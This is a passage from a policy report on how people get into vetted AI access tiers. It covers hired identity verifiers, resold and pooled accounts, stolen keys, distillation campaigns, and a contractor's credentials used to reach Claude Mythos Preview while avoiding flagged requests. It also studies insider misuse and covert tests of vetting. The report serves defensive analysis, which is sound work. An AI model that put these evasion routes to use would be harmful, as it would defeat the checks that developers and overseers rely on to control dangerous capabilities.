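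Identity checks may increase demand for other people's identity documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's new region rules took effect on November 12, some users said they had lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. Users in China who read those complaints have a good reason to pay for someone else's passport.

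Persona, the contractor that runs Anthropic's checks, analyzed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected for signs of fraud in the first half of 2026, across all the industries it serves. Fake images and other imitations held up to the camera made up 86.2 percent of them. Better detection of such fakes would do little to stop hired verifiers, because they show a live face and a genuine document.

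Limiting how often one person can verify raises the price of a verified account. Under OpenAI's limit of one verification per person, a seller needs a new recruit for every account. Requiring another selfie at an unannounced time would probably cost sellers more, because they would have to find the same recruit again. It would also annoy honest customers, so this check makes more sense for a few dozen people with exploit access than for millions of ordinary subscribers.

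The verifiers may be harmed the most. Qian warns that sellers can reuse a verifier's harvested face to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the verifier to deal with the consequences.

### Accounts sold or shared

Many sellers don't need false accounts. A $200-a-month Claude subscription allows far more use than the same money buys at pay-per-use prices, so resellers split one subscription among several customers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning from three American security agencies, describes Chinese AI firms buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers.

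Prices on criminal forums can be unreliable. A seller offered Okta's researchers a ready-made account at an AI video service for $40 in cryptocurrency, saying it was less likely to be shut down than a hacked one. The offer was a scam, and a well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller. Attempts to create accounts in bulk are common, though. The same service logged over 105,000 automated signup attempts from 251 internet addresses.

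The three agencies recommend that developers look for subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests, and for new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start. Okta recommends requiring a passkey at signup and has not yet seen passkeys in any signup fraud it tracks. Okta sells passkey logins, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but it concedes that passkeys won't stop a determined human from creating an account.

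Anthropic doesn't let customers change an account's email address after sign-up. This makes approved accounts harder to sell, perhaps by accident, because a buyer has to trust the seller not to take the account back.

None of this stops an approved customer from staying logged in and passing on other people's requests. The limit of 75 users in Anthropic's Red Team tier applies to accounts, and many people can use one account. The developer has to look at the requests to notice this, for example by checking for one tester who works around the clock on 30 unrelated targets.

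### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

A thief with a stolen key benefits from what the developer has learned about its rightful owner. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole AI keys in several of them and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. If the key had expired after seven days, they would have lost access for at least two of those weeks, unless they had stolen its replacement.

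Thieves look for keys on a large scale. One member of the same group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that programmers had left in the code. Techzine reported 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that found exposed AI systems and sold access to them. Because the servers were decoys, the figure indicates thieves' demand for access but not how much they obtain.

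In 2026, hackers used malware to take over Claude accounts without having to log in, because the owners were already signed in. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed the saved payment cards and refunded fraudulent charges, according to Paubox (2026), but hasn't disclosed how many accounts were affected. A hardware passkey protects the login, so it is little help once malware has copied the session. Anthropic requires managed devices with malware protection for Specialized Access, but its listed device requirement for the Red Team tier is only that the organization control the devices.

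The best-known legal case concerns a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), its members collected customers' credentials that had leaked onto public websites and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's own. They altered what the services would do and resold the access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. Providers in the group charged for various levels of service, at prices Microsoft didn't publish. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers described one operation with over 3,500 users, but the number may be wrong because several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame each other.

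Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It was preparing referrals to the police in several countries. No later judgment appears to be public.

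The lawsuit disrupted the group and exposed the identities of some members. Exposure deters a student who is worried about future employers, but it can't do much to someone in Iran who doesn't mind being named. Vetting Microsoft's customers could not have prevented any of this, since the accounts belonged to genuine customers who had been careless with their keys.

### Reseller networks

A reseller network, known in China as a transfer station, pools many accounts and sells access through them. The buyer sends a request to the reseller's server, which passes it to the developer under one of the pooled accounts. The developer's records show the server's location and the account holder's name. If the developer bans the account, the reseller loses one it was prepared to lose.

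The cheapest transfer stations charge about a tenth of the official price. Qian found a typical rate of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers bill. Resellers keep prices low by collecting free credits, abusing student and company discounts and splitting subscriptions. Some secretly substitute a cheaper model. They may also sell records of their customers' conversations, which are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said that the profit comes from these sales, but Qian couldn't verify how common they are. Outside China, Okta found a reseller that charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price and had 881 users.

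Few people in this business run all of it. Some supply phone numbers, while others open accounts, operate the servers or find customers. Qian argues that this division of labor makes the market hard to shut down, because banning one operator leaves its suppliers and customers in place, and a new service can be running within hours.

Several groups have tried to measure the market, but they have counted very different things. The largest count comes from Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic. It confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). In one American cluster, just over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 per relay. So many relays are probably small, and some may serve only their owner and a few friends.

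A much-repeated estimate that China has tens of thousands of resellers is less well supported. IANS took it from a Korean newspaper, which drew on The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The story's best-known detail, that six of about 30 tenants in a Beijing office building resell Claude, comes from one occupant of the building.

Researchers have also found resellers in the footnotes of scientific papers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, started with papers from two leading AI conferences. Of 92 projects that called a commercial model, 21 did so through an unofficial reseller. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed.

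Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 endpoints (each a model as offered by one service) from three of these resellers. Eleven of them, or 45.83 percent, failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent correctly through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. Others have since cited this result as if it covered all 17 services, but it covers only three. Still, it suggests that counts of resellers overstate the evasion, since some buyers who think they have got around a block are actually using a different model.

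A related practice is turning the free versions of AI products into a service that other programs can use. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that do this, drawing on 64 AI services. The study dated 93 percent of the projects to 2026, but older projects may have disappeared, so the growth is probably less steep than that figure suggests. About 19 percent of the routes it traced could choose or rotate among several accounts, which gets around the limit on each one. Of the 62 services with published terms, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved. The study covers only free access, so it doesn't show whether anyone can do the same with a vetted account.

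A reseller's accounts look ordinary one at a time, so the useful controls compare them with each other. A developer can look for accounts that share payment details or act in coordination, and can pool its findings with other developers and cloud providers. Team Cymru has given the relays' addresses to the affected companies. The three agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers to suspected extraction attempts so that the collected data is less useful. That would be a bad idea in a program for vetted defenders, because a false alarm could leave a hospital with a patch that doesn't work.

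### The extraction campaigns

The best evidence of how large reseller networks can grow comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

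| Company | Exchanges | What pointed to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts with shared payment methods and synchronized traffic; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

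Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach without doing anything wrong. Tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts gave the campaigns away. Looking for this kind of repetition works against someone who needs millions of answers, but it would probably miss someone who wants a single working exploit and doesn't have to repeat anything.

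Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, has long argued for tighter export controls, and published its conclusions without the underlying data. The joint warning of September 2026 supports its accusations, naming the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, although the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American developers. Qian objects to the way Anthropic and the White House describe resellers, as something a few laboratories built for extraction. She argues that the laboratories are customers in a much larger market. If she is right, stopping the laboratories would leave most of the resellers in business.

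Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, startup organizations and security research programs, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. All three offered something to people who said they belonged to a certain group, and false claims were evidently easy enough to make in bulk.

### Has anyone reached a trusted tier this way?

Everything above concerns ordinary access, where the developer checks little and keeps the filters on. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider used a false, bought or stolen account to reach a trusted-access tier. (The section "Malicious insiders in approved organizations" covers the unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview.)

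The nearest thing to an exception is in Anthropic's February list, which includes "security research programs", a phrase that sounds a lot like trusted access. Anthropic didn't explain what those programs unlocked or how many false accounts it found in them. Its current tiers date from October, after it had tightened the checks, so the earlier abuse isn't evidence that those tiers have failed. It does show that people were already lying about being security researchers when they had less to gain.

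The agencies also report that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found one distillation case on its Fable and Mythos-class models, and this may be it. Fable 5 is a public model, so Moonshot didn't need to pass as a vetted defender, and the filters still applied.

The lack of a known case is somewhat reassuring. Approved testers are a small group compared with the millions of ordinary accounts, and the resellers' usual customers have no use for an exploit. But the present tiers are only months old, and a convincing fake testing firm would look like a genuine customer until it did something conspicuous. Without published removal figures, the public can't tell whether there have been no cases or whether they went undetected.

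Serious hackers already use the resellers' tools. SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy* reports that Mandiant, Google's security-research firm, linked two popular relay programs to a hacking group with ties to China. The evidence is secondhand, but it suggests that the people a trusted tier is meant to keep out know this market well. If they got an approved account, they would already have the tools to share it.

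Some attackers may not need a false account. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, he could apply for Defense Access with his own passport and a genuine record of reported flaws.

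## Malicious insiders in approved organizations

An attacker who works for an approved company can get access to the model without a false passport or a stolen key. The company applied honestly, the developer checked it, and an administrator gave the attacker an account along with the rest of the team.

A developer that approves an organization has mostly checked the organization itself and whoever filed the application. The organization then decides who uses the model, within the seat limits of its tier, and can later change who has access. It hired those people to do a job and may never have considered which of them it would trust with a tool that writes exploits.

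Monitoring is also less useful here than against resellers, whose accounts stand out when a developer compares them with each other. Suppose a tester uses a model to write an exploit for one hospital's patient portal, with permission. The next day she asks for one for another hospital's portal, because a criminal has offered to pay for it. Her login, laptop, working hours and subject are all normal. The developer can't tell that her firm has no contract with the second hospital, and her manager, who could, doesn't see her prompts.

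### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group from a private online forum started using Claude Mythos Preview, which the project reserved for selected defenders. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, after the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. It found the model partly through details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its other models.

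Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor (Kachwala, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*).

Anthropic had vetted the Glasswing partners, but the contractor had access because it tested models for Anthropic. Even a perfect review of the partners would have missed it. A safety case that relies on a list of approved customers should also list the developer's suppliers, including outside testers, and explain how the developer vets their staff.

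The contractor's employee may have meant no harm, and the group reportedly described itself as curious. But its members avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape detection. A filter for dangerous requests would have had little to flag, and someone with worse plans could behave the same way until they needed an exploit. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg's report.

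David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, wasn't surprised by the leak. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. He was guessing, but 50 organizations with 40 users each would make 2,000 people. He also claimed that China must have gained access, but there is no evidence for this beyond the same reasoning.

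### Ransomware negotiators who worked for the attackers

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies hit by it often hire specialist firms to investigate the break-in and bargain with the attackers. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at one such firm, Sygnia, and Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino were negotiators at another, DigitalMint.

In 2023 the three men themselves attacked companies, using ransomware from a criminal group called ALPHV or BlackCat. They agreed to give the group 20 percent of any ransom, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. They had at least five targets, but only a medical device company in Tampa paid a ransom, of about $1.2 million. Bloomberg's *Ex-Cybersecurity Staff Charged With Moonlighting as Hackers* (2025) covered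 the first charges, against Goldberg and Martin.

Martino also betrayed his own clients. Five other BlackCat victims hired DigitalMint, which assigned him to negotiate for them, and he told the attackers how much each was prepared to pay. The five paid $75.3 million in total, according to *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations* (Thaler, 2026). One of them, a nonprofit, paid $26.8 million. All three men pleaded guilty. Goldberg and Martin got four years in prison, and Martino got 70 months in July 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

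Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the men used an AI model or that either firm had vetted access to one. But both firms were genuine security companies, and incident response is the first kind of work Anthropic lists for Defense Access. Each man also held the job he claimed, so his evidence of identity, affiliation and profession would have been valid.

DigitalMint had stricter controls than many companies. It says the client, the client's lawyers and the insurer had to approve everything a negotiator wrote, and that managers could log in and read the chats. Only three founders could send money. These controls turned up nothing unusual about Martino. DigitalMint suspended him on April 3, 2025, about two years after the scheme began, because the Justice Department told the company it was investigating him. The company believes he probably passed on the information from personal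 devices, which its approval rules and logs did not cover.

Better hiring checks might not have helped either. *Ransomware incident responder gave info to BlackCat cybercriminals during negotiations, DOJ alleges*, from The Record, reports DigitalMint's claim that both men were already involved in ransomware schemes when it hired them. CyberScoop's *Feds say another DigitalMint negotiator ran ransomware attacks* reports the company's claim that it didn't know. This account favors the company because it dates the men's involvement to before they were hired, but the Justice Department agrees that Martin joined after the conspiracy had begun. A background check on him could have found old convictions, but not a crime that nobody had discovered.

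### North Korean workers under false names

A company can also be mistaken about who its employee is. For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money for its government.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognize online fraud, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean IT worker as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews. His background check came back clean because he had used a real American's name, and his photo was an altered stock image. KnowBe4 caught him when his new work laptop began loading malware, and said that he got no access to its data. He may have been unusually careless. In 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran a "laptop farm" in her home so that such workers appeared to be in the United States. Prosecutors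 said more than 300 companies had employed people through her scheme.

If a company like this had vetted access, the worker could get a seat with a real company email address and a login through the company's own system. The developer would have checked only an administrator's ID. It could close part of this gap by checking the identity of every seat holder in tiers that unlock exploit development, which is affordable for 75 people or fewer. The worker would then have to show an ID document and a live face that matches it, or pay someone who could. That would be harder, though North Korea has already found helpers inside the United States.

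### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to two senators and several news organizations, killing five people and sickening 17. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland, had done it alone.

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against Ivins. Genetic tests traced the spores to a flask that he had created and kept. He had been alone in the laboratory late at night in the days before each mailing, which was unusual for him before and afterwards, and he couldn't give investigators a good reason. Investigators ruled out everyone else with access to the flask, partly because some lacked the skill to make such pure spores. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested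 the evidence.

The scientific evidence is weaker than the FBI's conclusion suggests. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), a committee of experts found the genetic similarities consistent with the flask but said the data did not rule out other sources. For example, investigators hadn't fully explored whether the same mutations could have arisen separately. The committee also noted that the flask wasn't the immediate source, since someone had to grow more spores from it. It made no finding on guilt and didn't see the classified material. The Department of Justice replied that the case had always rested on the whole investigation, not just on the science.

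ProPublica and two other newsrooms obtained a pair of 2002 security reviews, which found that any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have walked out with a few drops of anthrax. New hires handled deadly germs before their background checks were finished. One staff database left out 213 employees and still listed 80 who had left. AI providers that rely on a customer's list of seat holders could face the same problem.

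These doubts are more about who did it than whether someone with access could have. If the spores did come from the flask, whoever did it had either been admitted to a laboratory or got them from someone who had. If they came from elsewhere, the case is much weaker evidence about insiders, though the laboratory's lax security is a problem either way.

The army had vetted Ivins, but a panel of psychiatric experts appointed by a federal judge found that his long history of mental illness should have kept him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). Ivins left key information out during the clearance process, and investigators didn't follow up on conflicting answers (ABC News, 2011), so the army had in effect accepted his attestation. The panel concluded that investigators could have found the information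 in his medical record "had it been pursued", as quoted by Good Morning America. Ivins lost his access to the laboratory only in November 2007, after the FBI searched his home, according to an article posted by Rutgers NJMS, a medical school.

During the investigation, Ivins also gave the FBI samples of his own anthrax, which prosecutors later called questionable. AI developers face a similar problem when they ask a customer whether an odd request was legitimate, because the employee best able to answer may be the one who sent it.

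### How common malicious insiders are

Nobody has a good estimate of how many people in approved organizations would misuse a powerful model. The best records of a comparable group come from American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, because the government keeps a list of everyone with access.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates those laboratories, had approved 8,902 people as of the end of 2024. During that year it granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. The refusals are not a count of caught insiders, since the most common reason, which applied to seven of the 18, was that the person was in the United States unlawfully. The program also sent the FBI 14 matters for possible investigation that year, though a referral does not establish that a crime occurred.

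The program reports no illness or death among the public from work in its laboratories since it started in 2003. If about 9,000 people had access in each of 20 years, that makes 180,000 person-years without a known attack. When the count is zero, statisticians often divide three by the number of observations to get a limit the true rate probably doesn't exceed. Here that gives a rough limit of one attack per 60,000 person-years.

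This number probably understates the risk for an AI developer. It covers people who had passed an FBI check and worked under supervision, and it counts only harm that somebody noticed and traced. A scientist who copied a sample and kept it at home would not appear in it. Until the FBI settled on Ivins, a count of proven insiders would have left out the 2001 attack. More security workers than biologists will also be tempted, because cybercrime pays and spreading a disease usually doesn't.

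Counts of reported cases in security have the same weakness. The ransomware prosecution named three people, but according to Thaler's sources, Martino was discovered through the police operation against BlackCat in December 2023. Without that operation, the public count for both firms might still be zero. Nobody knows how many people do this kind of work, so the rate of such cases can't be calculated either.

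A developer can still calculate what different rates of misuse would mean for a program with 5,000 users. If 1 in 60,000 users misuses access in a given year, the chance that at least one person in the program does so is about 8 percent. At 1 in 10,000 it is 39 percent, and at 1 in 1,000 it is over 99 percent. Since no available evidence rules out the higher rates for security work, developers writing a safety case for a program of that size should assume that at least one approved user is malicious, and base their argument on what that person could do.

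### Remedies and who would run them

| Measure | Who runs it | Best evidence on it | AI programs that require it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background check on each user | The employer | Finds recorded offenses; little evidence that wider screening predicts misuse | Anthropic's Red Team tier; OpenAI's biology terms, "where appropriate" | The customer attests |
| Government risk assessment | The FBI, for pathogen laboratories | Refuses a few people each year on fixed grounds | None; officials help review Anthropic's Specialized tier | Anthropic doesn't publish what officials search |
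| Approval by two people | The customer | Would have hindered solitary night work like Ivins's | None for each request; Anthropic's in-house red teams confirm that someone approves each test | The customer attests |
| Narrow task scope | Developer and customer | Limits the harm without predicting who is dangerous | Both companies, through tiers and approved purposes | Filters, for the type of task but not the target |
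| Shared logs | Developer and customer | DigitalMint's open chat logs missed Martino | Most customers must accept retention; the customer need not review prompts | Developer reviews flagged traffic |
| Duty to report | The customer | Works only if a colleague notices and speaks up | OpenAI's biology programs, within 24 hours | Nobody can check for a report that never comes |

Background checks are worth having because they are cheap and some people have relevant convictions. Employers could go much further, as nuclear and chemical weapons programs do, with psychological evaluations, polygraphs, drug tests and credit checks. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, considered requiring this for pathogen research. Its report *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) found very little evidence that these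 tests identify dangerous insiders, and recommended against a national program. The board also worried that heavy screening would drive good scientists away and isolate those who stayed, which might make an insider attack more likely.

Malicious insiders are hard to screen for in large part because they are rare. Suppose a remarkably good test catches 90 percent of future attackers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. Among 10,000 people with one attacker, it would flag about 100 innocent people and probably the attacker. Steven Hatfill's case suggests what being wrongly flagged can be like. He had worked at the same army laboratory as Ivins, with access to the same strain of anthrax, and had filled several prescriptions for the drug that treats it. By August 2002 it was widely known that the FBI was investigating him. The FBI eventually cleared him, because he had never had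 access to the rooms that held the flask, and he had been taking the drug for an infection.

It is also hard to tell whether such a test works. The usual standard, quoted in the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), is that evidence must support what an employer infers from a score about how someone will behave at work. With one attacker in 20 years, there are almost no cases to check the scores against.

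The Ivins panel's finding that his records would have excluded him seems to suggest the opposite. But those records already existed, and the army only had to read them and ask about the contradictions. AI developers could do something similar at modest cost by picking a few firms each quarter and asking for proof that the background checks each firm attested to took place, without seeing the results.

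The government's security risk assessment is a check of electronic records, repeated every few years, that covers criminal and terrorism files an employer can't access. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI unit responsible for it had effective management controls and a clear standard for granting access. This is evidence that the government runs the check properly, but not that the check identifies future attackers. Its fixed list of disqualifying facts makes refusals easy to explain. A developer can't order such a check, so for now the closest equivalent is the joint review for Specialized Access.

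A rule requiring two people in the laboratory would have made it harder for Ivins to work alone at night. Later NSABB guidance, described in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, doesn't recommend the rule for broad use in laboratories and leaves each institution to weigh the risks and effects. Approving a target would take a second person about a minute, far less time than accompanying a scientist in a sealed laboratory. Before the model writes an exploit for a named system, a manager could enter that system in a list that testers can't edit. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets it receives, so such a list would let someone other than the tester set the scope.

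This combination of two-person approval and narrow scope is probably the best trade-off for the tiers that give access to exploits, but it still has gaps. Martin and Martino worked at the same firm, so one could have approved the other's targets. An independent bug hunter has no second person to give approval. A tester could also get an exploit for an approved target and then use it on every other company that runs the same software.

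Logs are more promising for catching misuse of AI than they were at DigitalMint. Martino could leak what he knew over a private phone, but someone who wants a model's help has to send the request to the model, so the developer's records contain the evidence. That evidence can be hard to recognize. For a testing firm, the developer could send a manager who doesn't use the model a weekly list of the systems the firm's testers had worked on, and the manager would immediately spot the second hospital. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, whose launch Kovacs (2026) covered in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, sends automated flags to the customer's staff, but a request is likely to be flagged only if it looks suspicious without knowledge of the contract.

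Reporting matters most after an employer has discovered an insider's misconduct. DigitalMint dismissed Martino in April 2025, and the press first named him that July. During those months, another approved firm could have hired him and given him access to a model without knowing about his past. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that developers share a list of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse, and that an institution that keeps vouching for bad users should lose its own access. DigitalMint says it is working with the Department of Homeland Security on a register of ransom negotiators. A shared list would need an appeals process, because one developer's mistake could otherwise shut an honest tester out of every program.

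### Does an expert insider gain much from a model?

One reply is that insiders at a security firm already know how to break into systems, so a model adds little to the harm they can do. If that were right, developers could worry less about approved users and concentrate on keeping novices out.

A tester who asks a model for an exploit she could write in an afternoon saves only an afternoon. On harder work the model can save much more time, as SpecterOps reported of GPT-5.6 Cyber, so a malicious insider with a few spare evenings could attack far more companies than she could without it.

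The ransomware case also casts doubt on the idea that experts have everything they need, because three professionals agreed to give up a fifth of their takings to use somebody else's ransomware and extortion platform. Relying on a gang also exposed them, if Thaler's sources are right that the police found Martino through BlackCat. A model that could replace some of what the gang supplied would leave an insider with fewer accomplices who might be caught, but the model's developer would have a record of the requests.

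Many insiders aren't experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers who could not otherwise write basic code were using Claude to pass technical interviews and keep their jobs.

In the anthrax investigation, the Justice Department counted Ivins among the very few anthrax researchers in the country who could make spores as pure as those used in the attacks. It ruled out other people with access partly because they lacked that skill. A model that supplied some of the missing knowledge would make more insiders capable of an attack, though it couldn't supply the hands-on skill. It would also make the culprit harder to identify, because investigators could no longer rule someone out for lacking the knowledge.

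## How to test a vetting system and estimate its failures

A developer can find out how often its checks fail by having people try to get past them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a test of its trusted-access programs. But investigators have posed as customers to test other systems that decide who may buy something dangerous, and every one of those systems let some of the investigators through.

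### Investigators who posed as customers

| Test | What the investigators did | How many got through | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive material, 2007 | Applied for two licenses for invented companies | 1 of 2 | The regulator generally requires a visit or a face-to-face meeting first |
| Radioactive material, 2016 | Applied for three licenses for invented companies with empty premises | 1 of 3 | More training for the officials who make the visits |
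| Radioactive material, 2022 | Placed three orders with forged licenses | 2 of 3 | No new rule by March 2026 |
| Company formation, 2010–11 | Made 7,146 requests for hard-to-trace companies | 8.7% of requests | Many countries tightened their ownership laws |
| Company formation, 2020–21 | Made over 5,400 similar requests | 10% of requests | No change reported |
| Synthetic DNA, made public in 2024 | Ordered from 38 suppliers | 36 of 38 | A US policy of November 2026 covers federally funded buyers |

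The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, ran the three tests on radioactive material. Hospitals and construction firms use such material, and a terrorist could put it in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most states license the companies that own it.

In the first test, GAO took about four weeks to get a genuine NRC license for a company that existed only on paper, according to its *Nuclear Security* (2007). The examiner had asked the company to certify that it would bring its equipment back to the office between jobs. The investigators faxed the certification, although the company had no office. Two suppliers then agreed to sell to them based on a copy of the license that the investigators had altered to remove the quantity limit. GAO made a nearly identical application in Maryland and withdrew it when state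 officials planned a visit, the NRC told the Senate. The NRC suspended its licensing program on June 1, 2007, and issued stricter guidance 11 days later, according to GAO.

The new visits helped, but only when the visitor looked closely. For GAO's *Nuclear Security*, a 2016 report with the same main title, investigators leased three vacant spaces and did nothing to make them look like working businesses. Officials rejected two of the companies because of what they saw. In the third case, the official accepted GAO's assurances, and the company got its license.

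In the test described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged licenses instead of applying for them. Two suppliers accepted the forgeries and shipped the radioactive material, and GAO refused the packages on delivery. A third order failed because someone recognized the license as a fake, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Sellers of the two most dangerous categories of material already have to confirm a buyer's license with the regulator, which would expose a forgery. GAO wants the same rule for the next category down, but the NRC's commissioners couldn't reach a decision in March 2024 and had done nothing further two years later.

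Anthropic already prefers to look up a certification at its source. Visiting every small testing firm is probably too expensive, but a developer could make an unscheduled video call to each one's office.

The largest test concerned shell companies, which have no real business and can hide who owns their money. International rules require the agents who set them up to identify the true owner. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports two rounds of emails from fictitious consultants to thousands of agents around the world. In the first round, 22 percent of the agents who replied asked for no identification. A customer would have had to approach about 11 agents to find one who didn't ask. Agents were strictest in offshore tax havens, where it would have taken more than 25 approaches, compared with about 10 in rich countries.

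Ten years later, after many new laws, the worldwide figure was 10 approaches. The two rounds covered different sets of agents, so the small decline may not reflect a real change, but the study found no sign of improvement. It counted offers rather than completed purchases, and some agents might have asked for a passport later.

Two other findings matter more for AI. First, the agents mostly treated risky-looking customers the same as safe-looking ones, although the rules call for closer checks on the risky ones. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes a similar result for banks. Second, official inspections were a poor guide to what agents did. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared results from the first-round style of test with the grades that international assessors had given each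 country for its rules. For two of the three relevant rules, the grades predicted virtually none of the variation in the agents' behavior, and for the third they explained less than 4 percent. An auditor who reads an AI developer's vetting policy and finds it excellent may therefore have learned very little about whom the developer lets in.

Countries also built public registers of company owners during those ten years, but the registers Findley and colleagues describe didn't verify what people entered. The British register listed an owner named Jesus Christ, living in "Heaven". Developers that match an applicant against an ownership register should find out whether anyone verified the entry.

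DNA suppliers did worst. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told the Senate that his team had ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's DNA from 38 companies, and that 36 shipped them. The orders were legal, and the FBI had approved the exercise. The customer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organization that does no laboratory experiments.

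Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, report that only one of the 36 suppliers asked for proof that a third party had authorized the work. It asked because it had noticed a toxin in the order, but it shipped the influenza DNA without comment. Several weeks after the FBI was due to speak to the suppliers, the team ordered again from eight of them, and all eight shipped.

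The test alone couldn't show which suppliers had missed the dangerous orders and which had noticed and shipped anyway. Several companies later said they had noticed but shipped because the orders were legal and asking questions would have lost them customers. An AI developer should likewise interview the reviewer after each failure to learn whether they missed the warning sign, which calls for training, or ignored it under pressure to approve customers, which calls for a different manager.

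Rules with penalties seem to have worked better than warnings. Edison and colleagues report that more of the suppliers serving French researchers started screening after France publicized a law with criminal liability in 2024. A 2024 US framework let suppliers attest to their own screening, and the Department of Homeland Security was supposed to develop a way to test them. It hadn't produced one by the time the administration changed, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

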